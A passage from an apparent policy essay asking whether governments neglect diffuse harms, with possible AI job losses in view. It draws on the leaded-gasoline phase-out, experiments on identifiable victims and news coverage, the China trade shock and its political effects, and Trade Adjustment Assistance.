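The legal scholar Daniel Farber thinks that laws like this refute Olson's theory, which he reads as predicting that environmental groups will not organize effectively and environmental laws will not pass. Farber attributes the laws to a "republican moment", a period when many citizens join movements and argue about the common good. Schroeder, in *Rational Choice Versus Republican Moment*, replies, like Munger, that Olson never ruled out such laws, because concentrated groups have the advantage only "other things being equal," which they seldom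 are. The defense is fair, but if the theory is compatible with both the passage and the failure of the Clean Air Act, it cannot by itself predict which diffuse harms from AI will go unregulated. Schroeder also concedes that his account doesn't explain why industry failed to stop the laws.

### Leaded gasoline

American companies began adding lead to gasoline in 1922 to stop engines from knocking. Workers making the additive at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, soon developed severe neurological symptoms. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that four-fifths of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Production stopped briefly, then resumed, although public health experts argued for a permanent national ban. According to Rosner and Markowitz (1985), part of the dispute was whether industry had to prove the product safe or health experts had to prove it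 dangerous.

The Bayway victims were few, severely harmed and in one place, and the cause was clear. They still got only a pause, so concentrated harms don't always bring a strong response. Everyone else breathed in lead in doses too small to feel. By 1970, according to figures in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, Americans were burning gasoline that contained almost a kilogram of lead per person per year. Lead can lower children's IQ and shorten their attention span, but parents could not tell which of a child's difficulties came from car exhaust.

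The companies that profited from lead also shaped the evidence about it. According to *Round and Round It Goes*, the lead industry dominated American research on lead from the 1920s, particularly through the scientist Robert Kehoe. Bellinger and Bellinger give several other reasons for the delay. The idea that a disease could do damage without obvious symptoms was new. Most children known to have lead poisoning came from families with little money or political power, and people tended to blame the families. Controlling lead would also have interfered with other things society wanted.

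In 1965, according to Global Health NOW, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed how much lead had accumulated in the environment and identified gasoline as the likely source. EPA ordered a reduction of lead in gasoline in November 1973, during an oil embargo. A large lead processor ran full-page newspaper advertisements claiming that the rules would waste a million barrels of oil a day. According to an account quoted by Daniels and colleagues, EPA responded by easing the first year's requirements and extending the final deadline, while slightly increasing the total cut in lead. The reduction also benefited carmakers, a powerful group outside the health field. They needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins catalytic converters, which they were installing to meet the Clean Air Act's limits.

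The most persuasive measurements came after this first rule. A national survey between 1976 and 1980 found that nearly 80% of young children had more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, and 99.8% had more than 5, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The current US threshold for intervention is 3.5. The survey also showed that average blood lead fell in parallel with the amount of lead in gasoline. Blood tests had made the harm visible, and this pattern made it much easier to attribute the harm to gasoline rather than to paint or food.

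This evidence was useful even though it was imperfect. Mother Jones' *A Little Bit of Chart History for Wednesday* (2017) describes an early chart that linked gasoline to lead poisoning in children and showed peaks every summer. EPA wrongly attributed the peaks to extra driving, but the conclusion that gasoline was to blame for the poisoning was correct.

Industry tried to reverse the reduction of lead in gasoline in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group that opposed these efforts. A 1985 EPA study that put a dollar value on the health benefits found that the benefits of reducing lead exceeded the costs by $700 million, as the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence* reports. EPA tightened the limits that March and took the final step in 1996. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observes that it took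 two years to put lead into gasoline and 60 to take it out. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the share of young children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and about 2000. It attributes most of the decline to the removal of lead from gasoline, though lead in food and paint fell too.

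### Conditions for success

In each of these cases, the government acted without millions of victims having to organize first. Ribicoff, Muskie and EPA officials already held public office, and people like Nader and Patterson supplied them with arguments. This fits Trumbull's view that officials can take up a diffuse cause before its beneficiaries do. Political competition and scandal helped bring about the regulation of cars and air pollution, but seem to have mattered less for lead.

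Measuring a harm helped most when it led people to a cause that someone could remove. Americans had known for decades that tens of thousands of people died on the roads each year, but people used the number to argue for regulating carmakers only after researchers showed that better car design could keep people alive in a crash. Counts of young people out of work may likewise have little effect until someone can show how much AI contributes and what would help.

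The laws also applied to a manageable number of companies. Tens of millions of people drove cars and burned leaded gasoline, but far fewer companies made the cars and the fuel. Relatively few companies develop frontier AI too, as Ball notes, but thousands of employers decide separately whether to open an entry-level vacancy, and no single product standard would cover all those decisions.

Crashes and smog killed people, and lead could impair a child for life. These cases show that governments sometimes act on serious risks that are widely spread or hard to see, but they are weaker evidence about how governments respond when each person loses only $10.

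Historians remember these laws because they passed, so they are a biased sample. Three successes would be far less impressive out of 300 harms of this kind than out of four. The features these successes share may also be common among failures. In the 1920s, opponents of leaded gasoline had expert advocates, a known culprit and workers' deaths to cite, but they lost. Finding out which conditions matter would require comparing the harms that governments regulated with similar ones they ignored.

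Diffuse harms that nobody regulated are harder to find, because they leave fewer hearings, court cases and statistics behind. Even the 1920s debate over leaded gasoline was nearly forgotten: according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*, none of the lawyers who went to court in 1974 over banning the fuel knew about it. The sample also understates how long governments take to regulate diffuse harms, because it includes only the delays that ended. Congress acted ten years after Ford's safety campaign and 22 years after Donora, and EPA acted about 50 years after Bayway.

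## Experiments on visible victims, news coverage and blame

Historians can't easily tell how much the General Motors scandal contributed to the car safety law of 1966, because so much else was happening at the time. Researchers can isolate such effects more easily when they control what people see, for example by giving randomly chosen groups news stories that differ in one detail. Sometimes the chance timing of events allows a similar comparison.

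### Identifiable victims

People often seem to care more about one specific person in need than about many anonymous ones, a tendency that psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. If voters and legislators share this tendency, they may neglect diffuse harms, whose victims are mostly known only through statistics.

The best-known test is Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). Participants in its four studies had just earned $5 for a short survey on technology, according to The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, and could donate some of it to a children's charity. In one study, people who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry African children gave $1.14, and those who read both gave only $1.43. People who were taught about this inconsistency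 gave less to the identified child and no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell.

The Rokia comparison changed several things at once, because she was a single person with a name, a photograph and a story. *Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tested a much narrower difference. In the laboratory study, people were more willing to compensate others for lost money when chance had already determined the losers than when it was about to, although they learned nothing else about the losers. In a field study, people gave more to a charity when it had already chosen the family that would benefit than when it would choose one later from the same list. This resembles the difference between a worker who has lost a job and one who will lose it next year. It is weaker evidence about victims whom nobody can identify, such as a graduate who would have been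 hired without AI.

Later research has found a much smaller effect. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. With a correlation of that size, about 52% of people who see an identified victim would give more than the median amount, compared with 48% of people who don't. The effect was most reliable in appeals for money that showed a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for needing help.

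Maier and colleagues (2024) then repeated part of the 2007 research with hypothetical donations and found no effect. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalog of replications, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in giving, with a 95% confidence interval that ran up to 0.3%. That result is hard to reconcile with anything like a doubling of donations, but it is consistent with the small average effect that Lee and Feeley found, since a correlation of .05 would explain 0.25% of the variation. Even that average may be too high, because Maier and colleagues also reanalyzed the earlier studies and found signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

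A more specific version of the claim is no better supported. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "identified victim" effect*, compared appeals for one victim with appeals for a group of eight, and reported that identifying victims raised contributions mainly when there was only one victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated one of the experiments with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT, they found no difference between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

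*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that people help less when there are more victims. But this research is about giving to charity, and a donor may reasonably feel that $5 can't solve a problem that affects millions. Legislators have less reason to feel that way about a law. Some studies of support for policies have even found that a single victim's story persuades people less than information about many victims.

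Parents who testify to Congress about a child's conversations with a chatbot may still influence legislators, but the donation experiments are weak evidence that they do. Such witnesses may also matter because they give reporters a story.

### News coverage and disaster relief

Two storms of similar size struck India about a year apart. The first killed 250 people and appeared on American television news. Two days later the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid. The second killed 278 people in May 1999, the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief.

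Eisensee and Strömberg tell this story to introduce *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, their study of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. About 10% of the disasters made the evening news, and 19% received relief from the main US office for foreign disasters. Because the worst disasters attract both reporters and aid, comparing covered disasters with uncovered ones would show little about whether coverage leads to aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at what else was in the news. The Olympic Games, for example, take up time on the evening news but are unrelated to how badly people abroad need help. They also measured how many minutes each broadcast spent on its top three stories. On the day of O.J. Simpson's acquittal in 1995, the average was 16.5 minutes of a half-hour program.

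Eisensee and Strömberg found that the US was less likely to declare a disaster during the Olympics, or when other big stories filled the news, even after they allowed for the numbers of people killed and affected. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. The researchers argue that news coverage is the only plausible explanation, although the Olympics might conceivably distract officials as well as reporters.

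Coverage also favored some disasters over others. To have the same chance of appearing on the news, a drought had to kill 40,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa had to kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a comparable pattern in 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign media paid much more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

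Like many diffuse harms from AI, droughts arrive slowly, with no single day on which they become news. But they were among the disasters most likely to get US relief, probably because they killed and affected the most people per event. A lack of coverage can evidently make a response less likely without preventing it, at least when officials can learn the size of the harm in some other way. Aid officials could get estimates of how many people a drought had affected, but officials have no comparable count of vacancies lost to AI.

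The decisions in this study were also smaller and quicker than passing a law. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 without asking Congress, although much more aid could follow. A bill takes months or years and needs many people's agreement, so a week of competing news should matter less. Eisensee and Strömberg could not tell why coverage had an effect. Viewers may have lobbied for aid, or officials may have wanted good publicity or taken the coverage as a sign that the public cared.

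### Relief and preparedness

Officials who want good publicity have a reason to prefer helping disaster victims to preventing disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US government disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage, and concluded that voters' behavior leads the government to spend too little on preparedness.

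People who receive relief know what they lost and who helped them, while people who benefit from preparedness may never learn that a flood would otherwise have ruined their homes. But relief also gives voters money, so they may reward the president because they gained from the spending rather than because they sympathize with visible victims.

A 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarized in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found more public interest in preparedness than earlier work had suggested. Legislators, however, typically think the public cares more about relief. The earlier and newer findings could both be correct, since people may favor preparedness in surveys but not know by election day whether the government has paid for any. And even if voters would reward prevention, legislators who don't expect them to will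 neglect it.

### Blame for lost jobs

Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, tested whether the explanation given for a layoff affects what people want the government to do. They analyzed answers from 5,685 Americans recruited online in mid-2018. Most read a short article about a garment plant that was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk. Different groups read that the cause was new technology, falling demand, bad management or a move of production abroad. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no job losses. Everyone then chose one of three government responses: do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports.

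Reading about the closure reduced the share of people who preferred no action from 19% to 10%. Support for restricting imports rose from 9% to 20%, while support for financial help stayed at about 70%.

Blaming the closure on trade raised support for import restrictions two to three times as much as blaming it on technology or falling demand. In the versions about moving production abroad, replacing "France" with "Cambodia" raised that support by another six percentage points. Hillary Clinton supporters who read an article blaming trade became as protectionist as Donald Trump supporters who had not read one. Bad management was the only cause that made people want more financial help for workers. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that readers did not want to reward the managers, who would also have benefited from import restrictions.

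This is good evidence that attribution matters, because every version involved the same 900 jobs in the same town. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found a similar pattern in elections, where voters punished presidents more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other lost jobs. But the experiment is weaker evidence that people forgive machines. Readers who blamed technology had no option to tax it or slow it down, only to restrict imports, which had nothing to do with the closure.

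Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring provokes particular anger because, unlike automation, it benefits an identifiable group of outsiders. AI could be an intermediate case, since nobody abroad takes the job but a few famous companies sell the software.

Politicians and reporters also influence who gets the blame. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) studied news coverage of General Motors' decision to close a plant in Lordstown, Ohio. In their sample, 54% of articles mentioned market forces as a cause, 45% mentioned the company and 27% the government. But 32% of headlines named a politician, and only 6% referred to market forces.

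People can also blame the wrong cause. Mutz (2021) argued that Americans often misattribute job losses. Consistent with this, Wu (2022) found in a 2016 national survey that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade and want less immigration, even after Wu allowed for how exposed their jobs were to imports and offshoring. These workers may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, so the finding doesn't prove that they blamed foreigners for the effects of automation.

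"No Rage Against the Machines", a paper by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, used three experiments to test whether correcting misplaced blame changes which policies people want. Making people more aware of automation did not reduce their opposition to globalization or raise their support for policies to prepare workers (Berkman Klein Center, 2019), even when they saw evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019).

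A story about one garment plant changed people's answers, while information about automation in general did not. This may be because 900 workers in a named town are easier to care about than a risk spread over the whole country, as the claim about diffuse harms would predict. But Zhang asked about different policies than Di Tella and Rodrik did, and the largest changes in the garment experiment came from versions that blamed trade.

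### Experiments on AI and jobs

Newer experiments on AI specifically mostly support Zhang's view that general warnings change little. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one in which Zhang and Anil Menon gave people different forecasts of when "transformative" AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog. The forecasts slightly affected how much people worried about their jobs, but made no meaningful difference to their support for measures such as retraining.

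An average effect near zero can hide large changes in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the US and Germany scientific information about how automation was likely to affect jobs. The information reduced their concerns overall, but it changed their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs about the future of work.

In the largest of the AI experiments, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, attributed to a fictitious politician, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

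The pessimistic statement raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had little effect on support for most specific policies. Support for redistribution rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. No differences remained in a follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later, although a US presidential election had taken place in between.

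Battiston and colleagues also asked people whether they would sign a Change.org petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by three to four percentage points, and the pessimistic one had no significant effect. The researchers conclude that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize. That seems too broad, since a politician who wanted to mobilize people against AI would presumably use the pessimistic message. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign but only about 3% did, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on surveys.

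Showing people what AI can do in their own jobs may affect their policy views more than general statements do. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others (2025) in which workers watched videos of a language model performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. The garment experiment did not include AI regulation or automation taxes as options, so people may be less forgiving of technology than its results suggest.

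In an experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024, *Rage Against the Machine?*) assigned some participants to use generative AI. These participants felt no more at risk of losing their jobs and liked the technology more, but they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. If this holds more widely, support for a safety net doesn't depend entirely on people seeing themselves as victims.

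It is unclear whether AI will provoke the kind of anger that trade has. Borwein and colleagues (2024) found that candidates gain less by promising to protect workers from automation than from offshoring. But Magistro, Borwein and colleagues concluded from an experiment with 6,000 people that attitudes toward AI and globalization have common foundations (*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*).

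Based on the AI experiments, people who see a specific threat may want to restrict the technology rather than compensate its victims, which qualifies the earlier findings. But much of the fieldwork dates from 2024, and opinions may have changed since. Employers now openly blame AI for many layoffs, so people can picture someone losing a job to it without watching a researcher's video.

### Testing diffuseness by itself

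None of these experiments varies diffuseness alone. The appeals about Rokia and about millions of hungry children differed in the number of victims and in how vividly donors could picture them. A volcanic eruption is both faster and easier to film than a drought. Di Tella and Rodrik came closest to changing one thing at a time, but they changed the cause of the harm, and the harm always fell on one plant.

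Their design would be easy to adapt to AI. One group of readers could learn that a company is replacing 900 workers in Creekstown with AI, and a second group that 900 employers across the country are each replacing one worker. A third group could read that 900 employers each left a vacancy unfilled because of AI. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of clustering, and comparing the second and third would show whether people care less about jobs never offered than about jobs lost. To test whether the size of each person's loss matters, researchers could keep the total loss of income fixed and vary only how many people share it.

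*Beliefs about AI Exposure and the Demand for Redistribution*, an experiment registered for late 2026, will test whether people's beliefs about how many workers are highly exposed to AI affect how much redistribution they want. It is part of a Japanese survey that reaches about 10,000 people in each round. Respondents will estimate how many of every 100 working people have highly exposed jobs. The experiment concerns how widespread the risk is, but not how much each person stands to lose.

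Even a clear result from such experiments would show only what people want, which is one of several influences on what governments do. Legislators also hear from lobbyists, donors and party leaders. Readers of the adapted article might care equally about all 2,700 workers, but only the 900 in Creekstown would share a workplace and a representative in Congress.

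## The China shock and how politicians responded to it

From the early 1990s to about 2010, growing imports from China eliminated many factory jobs in the United States, especially in parts of the Southeast and Midwest. Economists call this the China shock. It affected real voters, whose representatives had to decide how to respond, whereas the plant closure in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment was hypothetical.

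Most economists had expected the losses to be diffuse. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, illustrate the old reasoning with furniture factories near Hickory, North Carolina. If the factories closed, their workers would find other jobs or move away, and the added competition for work would slightly lower wages for similarly skilled people across the country. Hickory's former furniture workers would end up little worse off than service workers in Houston or Miami. Hanson told Planet Money that economists "thought we could handle moving a couple of million manufacturing workers" into other industries.

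### Measuring the losses

Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the continental United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that each form one local labor market. They then measured each zone's exposure, meaning how far Chinese imports competed with the goods its workers made. Write *s_j* for the share of a zone's workers employed in industry *j*, Δ*M_j* for the growth in US imports of that industry's goods from China, and *A_j* for what Americans spent on those goods at the start of the period. The zone's exposure, in percentage points, is

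100 × the sum over all industries of (*s_j* × Δ*M_j* / *A_j*).

Suppose 10% of a zone's workers make furniture and the zone's other industries face no new competition. If Chinese furniture imports grow over a decade by an amount equal to 20% of US spending on furniture, the zone's exposure is 2 percentage points. Between 2000 and 2012, average exposure was 0.89 points per decade.

A simple comparison of exposed zones with others could be misleading, because imports also depend on what Americans want to buy. If Americans wanted more furniture, Chinese imports and jobs in Hickory might rise together, which would hide the damage from competition. The researchers therefore used only the part of import growth that they could predict from China's exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. When China sells more furniture to all these countries at once, the most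 likely reason is that Chinese factories have become more productive. The method could still go wrong if tastes or technology changed in the same way in every rich country. To reduce this risk, they adjusted for the share of each zone's workers who did routine tasks that machines might take over.

They estimate that by 2019 Chinese competition had lowered the share of working-age adults employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, or 55% of the total decline since about 2000. Other industries made up for little of this, and total employment fell by 86% as much as manufacturing employment did. The population shrank detectably only among immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. The losses persisted nine years after Chinese imports leveled off. Government benefits replaced very little of the lost income, although Trade Adjustment Assistance existed to help workers displaced by imports.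 According to Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025), children in exposed regions became more likely to live in poor, single-parent households, and more working-age adults died, mainly men who overdosed on drugs.

National totals are less certain than these local comparisons. Planet Money reports that trade with China eliminated about 1.5 million manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007, roughly a quarter of all the manufacturing jobs lost in that period. SciTechDaily gives a figure of 2.4 million jobs of all kinds by 2011. The local comparisons measure only differences between places. If employment fell by two points more in exposed zones than elsewhere, the exposed zones may have lost two points while the others stayed the same, or lost one point while the others gained one. *You Autor Know*, a critique from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that people have widely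 misunderstood the research by overlooking this distinction, which Autor, Dorn and Hanson make themselves. The distinction matters less for the politics, since a representative from Hickory answers to voters there, regardless of what happened to jobs elsewhere.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) followed individual workers through government records from 2000 to 2019. It found that after 2010 the exposed places gained more jobs than they had lost, but that the workers, on average, did not recover. The new jobs were mostly in low-paying services such as shops, hospitality and schools, and went disproportionately to women, college graduates, immigrants and minorities. People who had worked in manufacturing in exposed places were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to stop working or take lower-paid jobs, and less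 likely to move to another commuting zone.

This finding and the 2021 finding that employment never recovered can both be true, because the two studies measured employment differently. The 2021 study measured the share of current residents with jobs, while the newer one compared the number of jobs with the original population. If a zone starts with 100,000 adults and 70,000 jobs and ends with 110,000 adults and 73,000 jobs, it has gained 3,000 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 70% to 66%.

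A concentrated harm can therefore become harder to see. An official who counted jobs in such a zone in 2019 would conclude that it had recovered. The official would need records of individual workers to find out that the former factory workers had not.

### Votes in Congress

Members of Congress had to take positions on Chinese imports long before economists measured the damage. Every year from 1990 to 2001, the House voted on whether to keep tariffs on Chinese goods at the low rates most trading partners enjoyed, which averaged 4%, or let them rise to an average of 34%. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, effective when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Before that decision, Representative Eva Clayton, who represented eastern North Carolina, asked, "Must eastern North Carolina lose in order for the Research Triangle to gain?" (quoted in Che, Lu and colleagues,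 2021, *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*). The Research Triangle is a prosperous center of universities and technology companies in the same state.

Local losses influenced these votes, but less than ideology did. Bombardini, Li and Trebbi found in *Did U.S. Politicians Expect the China Shock?* that greater exposure in a member's district lowered support for China's trade status by 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 13 to 17 points for ideology. Their tests of what politicians knew when they voted suggest that legislators could have foreseen the damage in the early 1990s, but not around 2000, when China was entering new industries. Congress thus made China's trade status permanent when members were less able to tell which districts would suffer.

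Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, studied House votes from 1990 to 2010. They found that competition from Chinese imports made members vote in a more protectionist direction on trade bills but did not change their votes on anything else. It had no effect on whether incumbents won reelection, whether they faced a primary challenge or which party held the seat. The change in voting was about twice as large in competitive districts as in safe ones, as Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2019) note in *Importing Political Polarization?*

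Feigenbaum and Hall conclude that incumbents protected themselves by taking the positions their voters wanted. The members most at risk of losing changed their votes the most, which would be harder to explain if incumbents had kept their seats because voters didn't blame them for the imports.

If voters reward members of Congress for taking a position, members can satisfy them without changing any law. In the 2000s, many rank-and-file House Democrats voted against free trade agreements that their leaders supported. Members from districts exposed to Chinese imports were also more likely to back foreign policy bills that rebuked China. These votes show that the members paid attention, but the votes did nothing for a furniture worker unless enough other members voted the same way.

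The evidence also doesn't quite show that concentrating a harm increases the response to it. If the 1.5 million lost jobs had been spread evenly over the 435 House districts, each would have lost about 3,400. If each lost job shifts a member's voting by the same small amount, those even losses would move the House as a whole just as far as losses of 10,000 in some districts and none in others. Concentration increases the total response only if large local losses have a disproportionate effect, perhaps because a closed factory makes the news and scattered layoffs don't.

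### Which party gained

Studies of elections seem to disagree about which party benefited from the China shock. Che and colleagues measured a county's exposure by how much tariffs on the goods it produced would have risen if China had lost its low rates. Congress had set the higher rates in 1930, so they could hardly be a response to particular industries' problems in the 1990s. Comparing House elections from 2002 to 2008 with those of the 1990s, they found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure raised the Democratic share of a county's vote by 2.2 percentage points. This advantage had disappeared by 2016. They found no significant effect on presidential voting through 2008.

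Autor and colleagues, by contrast, found that exposed districts became more likely to elect Republicans in every House election from 2010 to 2016. The winners were conservative rather than moderate Republicans. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those with a majority of minority residents became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Both became less likely to elect moderate Democrats. An earlier version of the paper, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2016), attributed the ideological shift between 2002 and 2010 to newly elected members, not to incumbents who changed how they voted. This fits Feigenbaum and Hall's finding that incumbents changed their votes only on trade.

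Much of the disagreement over which party gained comes from when the studies start. Suppose Democrats won 48% of the vote in an exposed county in the 1990s, 50% in the 2000s and 48% in 2016. A study that starts in the 1990s would find a temporary Democratic gain, while one that starts in 2002 would find only a move toward Republicans. Che and colleagues got similar results from both measures of exposure when they applied them to the same years and areas.

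A party can also gain votes without gaining seats. Autor and colleagues found that Republicans were especially successful at raising their vote share in competitive districts, where a small change can decide the winner. Democrats gained votes in uncompetitive districts but won no additional seats there.

Changes in the parties' positions may explain why voters switched. Che and colleagues compared Democrats and Republicans who narrowly won their seats and found that Democrats were much more likely to vote for trade restrictions in the early 2000s. From 2012 to 2016, Republicans opposed trade at least as often as Democrats. Voters in exposed areas may therefore have kept supporting whichever party seemed more likely to protect them. But this doesn't easily explain why majority-white areas and other areas moved in opposite directions. Autor and colleagues suggest that hard times may have intensified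 competition for public money or strengthened racial identities, and that politicians may have exploited such divisions. They could not determine which explanation was right.

### The tariffs of 2018

By 2016, presidential candidates in both parties opposed new trade agreements, and Donald Trump was calling for a 45% tariff on Chinese goods. The Trump administration began imposing large tariffs in 2018, 17 years after China joined the World Trade Organization and about eight years after its share of US imports leveled off. The average US tariff on Chinese goods rose from 3.1% to 21.0% by the end of 2019 (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2026, *Help for the Heartland?*). The China shock probably contributed to the decision to impose tariffs, since exposed counties had moved toward the Republican presidential candidate, but a different winner in 2016 might have chosen another policy.

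Autor, Beck and colleagues compared commuting zones to see whether the tariffs brought back jobs. They estimate that through 2023 US tariffs raised the employment rate by an average of 0.07 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The top of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 points, whereas the earlier estimates imply that the China shock lowered the employment rate by about 1.3 points. Protected companies' sales revenue rose, but at least half of the increase came from higher prices. These companies also increased their spending on machinery considerably more than their payrolls.

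The tariffs were more successful at winning votes. The same researchers estimate that US tariffs raised Trump's share of the two-party vote by about 0.8 percentage points on average in the 2020 and 2024 elections. They calculate that without the trade war, Trump would have lost Wisconsin and Michigan in 2024 and won Pennsylvania by only about 4,000 votes. These state calculations are rough, because a 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about 0.1 to 1.5 points.

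Earlier studies reached different conclusions. Some found that other countries' retaliatory tariffs contributed to large Republican losses in the 2018 congressional elections, and one found only a small net benefit to Trump in 2020. Autor, Beck and colleagues attribute the differences partly to which election each study examined and how it measured the tariffs. Their study covers a longer period and more narrowly defined industries.

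Trump's supporters seem to have understood the economics of the tariffs. In an August 2019 poll, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, but 60% agreed that American consumers were paying for them. People in protected zones were no more likely than others to say their incomes had risen. The researchers suggest that voters valued the confrontation with China for its own sake, especially where the China shock had been worst. The predicted gain for Republicans was 1.07 points in zones with above-median exposure to the shock and 0.46 points elsewhere. But the more exposed zones also received more than twice as much tariff protection, which could account for the whole difference.

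When China and other countries retaliated with tariffs on American goods, including crops such as soybeans and cotton, the US government compensated farmers. It had paid them $5.3 billion before the end of 2018 and more than $23 billion by early 2020. Unlike the US tariffs, these payments measurably raised local employment, but they matched the losses poorly. North Dakota and Montana, for example, received large payments per person despite limited exposure to the retaliation.

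Factory workers had waited many years for a policy that brought them no measurable gain in jobs, while farmers received money within months. Both groups were geographically concentrated, so something else must explain the difference. Farmers had the kind of established organizations that Olson described. The government's trade war had plainly caused their losses, and officials could calculate payments from their acreage. The hardest-hit farming areas also voted heavily for the president's party. The comparison can't show how much each advantage mattered.

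### Was the China shock itself neglected?

One could object that the China shock shows neglect rather than a strong response to concentrated harm. Congress made low tariffs permanent just before the worst losses, and the tariffs that eventually followed did little for the workers. This is good evidence that concentrated harm does not guarantee effective help. Autor, Dorn and Hanson describe a comparable experience in coal-mining regions, where employment rates were still depressed more than 25 years after coal's decline began in 1980.

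But the long wait for tariffs is weak evidence that politicians neglected the affected workers. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* reports that trade with China benefited the US economy slightly overall, partly through cheaper goods. Autor, Dorn and Hanson say few economists would see their results as a reason for more trade protection. A government could reasonably have let the imports in and compensated the workers. The stronger evidence of neglect is that government benefits replaced only a small part of what people in exposed places lost.

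Organized opposition probably also contributed to the delay. Between 1995 and 2005, factories under contract to multinational companies produced 55% of China's manufacturing exports. Some American manufacturers were cutting jobs at home while expanding abroad, so companies that might otherwise have lobbied for protection had reason to oppose it. In Wilson's terms, restricting these imports was interest-group politics, with concentrated interests on both sides. The workers lost, but a diffuse group facing the same opposition might have done worse.

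Geographically concentrated losses give some legislators a strong reason to act, but a bill needs a majority, and members from places that lost little have less reason to support it. A few closely divided states can decide a presidential election, however, and the zones that gained the most protection from the 2018 tariffs were disproportionately in such states. This may help explain why a president finally acted.

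Comparing the China shock with a similar but more widely spread loss of jobs would help show that politicians underweight diffuse harms. The obvious comparison is with the other three-quarters of the manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2007. Automation eliminated some of them, and no president has responded to labor-saving machines with anything like the 2018 tariffs. But automation also hit particular manufacturing towns hard, so concentration alone can't explain the different responses. Trade also gave voters a foreign country to blame, which made people more protectionist in Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment.

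## Trade Adjustment Assistance and the workers it missed

When President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to lower trade barriers in 1962, he said that those hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact." That year's trade law included Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered income support and training. The workers it was meant for were unusually easy to identify, since hundreds might lose their jobs at the same factory in the same month. Yet Equitable Growth concludes that the program left out millions of the people it was presumably meant to help.

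### How workers qualified

The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2019) describes two stages that workers had to pass. In the first, they had to show as a group why they had lost their jobs. Three or more workers, or their union, employer or state, sent a two-page petition to the US Department of Labor. An investigator then decided whether foreign trade had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs, meaning it was an important cause but not necessarily the biggest one.

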